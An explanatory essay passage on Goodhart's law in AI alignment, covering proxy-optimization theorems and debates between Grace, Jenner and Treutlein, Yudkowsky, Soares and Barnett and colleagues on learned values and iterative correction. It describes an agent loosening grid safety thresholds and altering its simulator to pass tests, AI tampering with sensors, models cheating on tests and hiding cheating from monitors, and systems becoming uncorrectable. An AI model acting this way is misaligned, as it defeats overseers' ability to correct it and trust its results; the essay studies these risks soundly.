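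They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. Their argument depends heavily on how strong that tendency is. Suppose the city has 500 equally good Italian restaurants. If they all have free tables on the same nights, the chance of finding one is still 1%, and we still need about 550 bits. But if their free tables are independent, the chance that at least one has a table is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and we need less than 6 bits.

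Broad categories such as "the power grid works normally" are probably attainable in most situations, but they may contain bad outcomes that look like good ones. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing tests in a simulator. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid appears to work normally but now risks a catastrophic blackout.

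Another assumption of the theorem is that the true goal is independent of what the environment makes attainable. But people mostly want things that someone has achieved before, such as health, food and company, so a good attainable outcome could be easier to specify than the theorem implies.

The model also leaves out correction during use, which Marklund and colleagues name as a possible remedy. They note that developers usually stop training a system before releasing it, so the released system may not be optimizing any fixed score. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a system would cause a catastrophe, though it might behave as if it were pursuing a fixed goal.

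A third theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", explains why limited optimization can work. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimization together improve on the starting point, provided that some plans that seem equally good in advance turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way for a designer to find the right level.

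### Learned faces and learned values

AI systems can use examples to learn things that nobody can write down. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that they might learn human values closely enough this way. The argument is part of a list of gaps in the case for existential risk from AI, which she wrote for the research group AI Impacts. She thought other people could probably fill some of those gaps.

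Grace was responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had argued that human value is "fragile". For example, if someone listed everything people value except their dislike of boredom, the best possible future according to that list might be one pleasant moment repeated forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but a program that learns from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and forgetting boredom is the same kind of mistake. She also points out that people's values differ, so an AI system with slightly different values might be no worse than another human in charge. The important question is how close an AI system's values need to be to human values.

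In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Jenner and Treutlein agree that a tiny error everywhere does little harm, but they worry about a proxy that is almost perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others. For example, an AI system might tamper with every sensor so that everything looks fine to the people watching. People with very different values would all object if they knew, but a proxy trained on their judgments might give this outcome a high score.

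They also think the comparison with faces doesn't hold for superhuman performance. A program can generate realistic faces by imitating examples, but there are no examples of plans better than any human could make. A developer could instead search for the plan that a learned scorer rates highest, but the image that a face detector rates as most face-like doesn't look like a face.

Defenders of the comparison respond that people don't use face generators this way. A typical generator produces an ordinary face when asked for the one at the center of its distribution. People also don't choose friends by searching for whatever most strongly activates the part of their brain that recognizes friends. An AI system could likewise use a learned concept to guide its plans without searching for the input that scores highest on that concept.

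The translation results support both sides, because the same learned score worked well under narrow search and terribly under exhaustive search. Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for systems that imitate people and least convincing for systems that train or search hard against a learned score. Faces are also an easier case, because people recognize them almost perfectly but can misjudge whether a plan is good.

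Learned systems can also be reliable even if they make mistakes that people wouldn't. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that image classifiers can fail on altered pictures that wouldn't fool a human, yet may be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training examples. He thinks AI systems with somewhat alien motivations might be similar, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations in systems smarter than humans.

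### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's name for the general problem combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse is a result from decision theory that the option with the highest estimate is probably one we overrated, which resembles the regressional mechanism.

*Goodhart's Curse* illustrates this with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the errors in our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will typically be around $12. Each bad action has about a 37% chance of looking better than that, so we will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

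This is a reversal if we could have done nothing instead. It happens because the actions with the most uncertain estimates are also the bad ones. If all ten estimates were equally reliable, the error would do little damage. We could avoid the error by being more skeptical of uncertain estimates, if we knew which ones were uncertain. *Goodhart's Curse* objects that a wide enough search would then find the options whose uncertainty we had underestimated.

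The article concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions under which the problem occurs, and that the jointly normal case is a counterexample.

It also gives the example of an AI system that counts smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles, but filling the universe with microscopic smiley faces would produce far more. A weak optimizer could only make people smile, so the proxy would look good. The empty translation was a similar but less extreme case.

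A common proposal is "mild optimization", where a system does a task well enough instead of searching for the highest possible score. A participant in the discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that this only weakens the bias toward overrated options. But weakening the bias may be enough, just as stopping at the peak was enough in the best-of-n example. Knowing when to stop is the more serious difficulty, especially if the true goal is hard to measure.

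### Correction when errors are irreversible

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the usual cycle of releasing a technology and repairing its faults will keep working for AI. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before and a time after AI systems become able to kill everyone. Engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it on the first try.

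Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, and people could find and fix problems at each one. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept patching the problems it observed.

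This is a good argument against the idea that developers will get no warning. But the intermediate levels help only if the problems that appear there resemble the later ones. A system too weak to take over can't reveal what it would do if it were strong enough. In terms of the earlier table, Barnett and colleagues expect most failures to appear at early steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most important ones to appear late.

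*Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want an AI system to reject any opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they can't safely test this by offering a real one. They can offer a fake one, but a capable system may recognize the test.

Even a small risk adds up if the errors are irreversible. Suppose each new generation of systems has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through ten generations without such a disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people could recover from each failure, the same error rate would mean, on average, one failure and repair every twenty generations.

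Correction also takes time. If AI capabilities grew very quickly, people might not notice an error and intervene before systems became much stronger.

### Correction when errors are hidden

Some errors are hard to see even if nobody hides them. Pessimists describe a future in which AI systems run most of the economy and obey the law, while people gradually find it harder to get what they want. There may be no single fault to repair, because every company's reported results still look good. Barnett and colleagues' examples of successful iteration, such as cars and planes, mostly involve failures that are easy to notice.

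Errors are harder to correct when the system hides them. Recent language models have already cheated on tests and, when asked, identified that kind of cheating as contrary to the user's wishes.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and a monitor detects four fifths of this cheating, so the measured rate is 8%. Developers then train the model until the monitor detects nothing. If the training removed only the detectable cheating, the true rate is now 2%. If the model replaced every detectable method with an undetectable one, the true rate is still 10%. The measured rate is zero in both cases, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart.

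A system may also stop responding to correction without hiding anything. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a hypothetical AI system whose designers have defined its goal as whatever human brains want, in some precise technical sense. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful information about the goal. Later it scans a brain and learns everything that the definition requires. If the definition was slightly wrong, the system may conclude that people want to be given heroin, and further shouting won't change its estimate because it has nothing left to learn about the definition. Its designers would have had to correct the definition while the system was still uncertain about what it required.

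Developers might use an existing AI model to check its successor, giving the existing model much more computing time than the successor had. They could also use probes to examine the successor's internal activity. The checks could then improve along with the systems being checked.

The value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If the older model and the probes each miss 20% of serious errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%. KataGo's games against itself had this problem because both players had the same weaknesses, and successive language models from one company may also share many of their errors.
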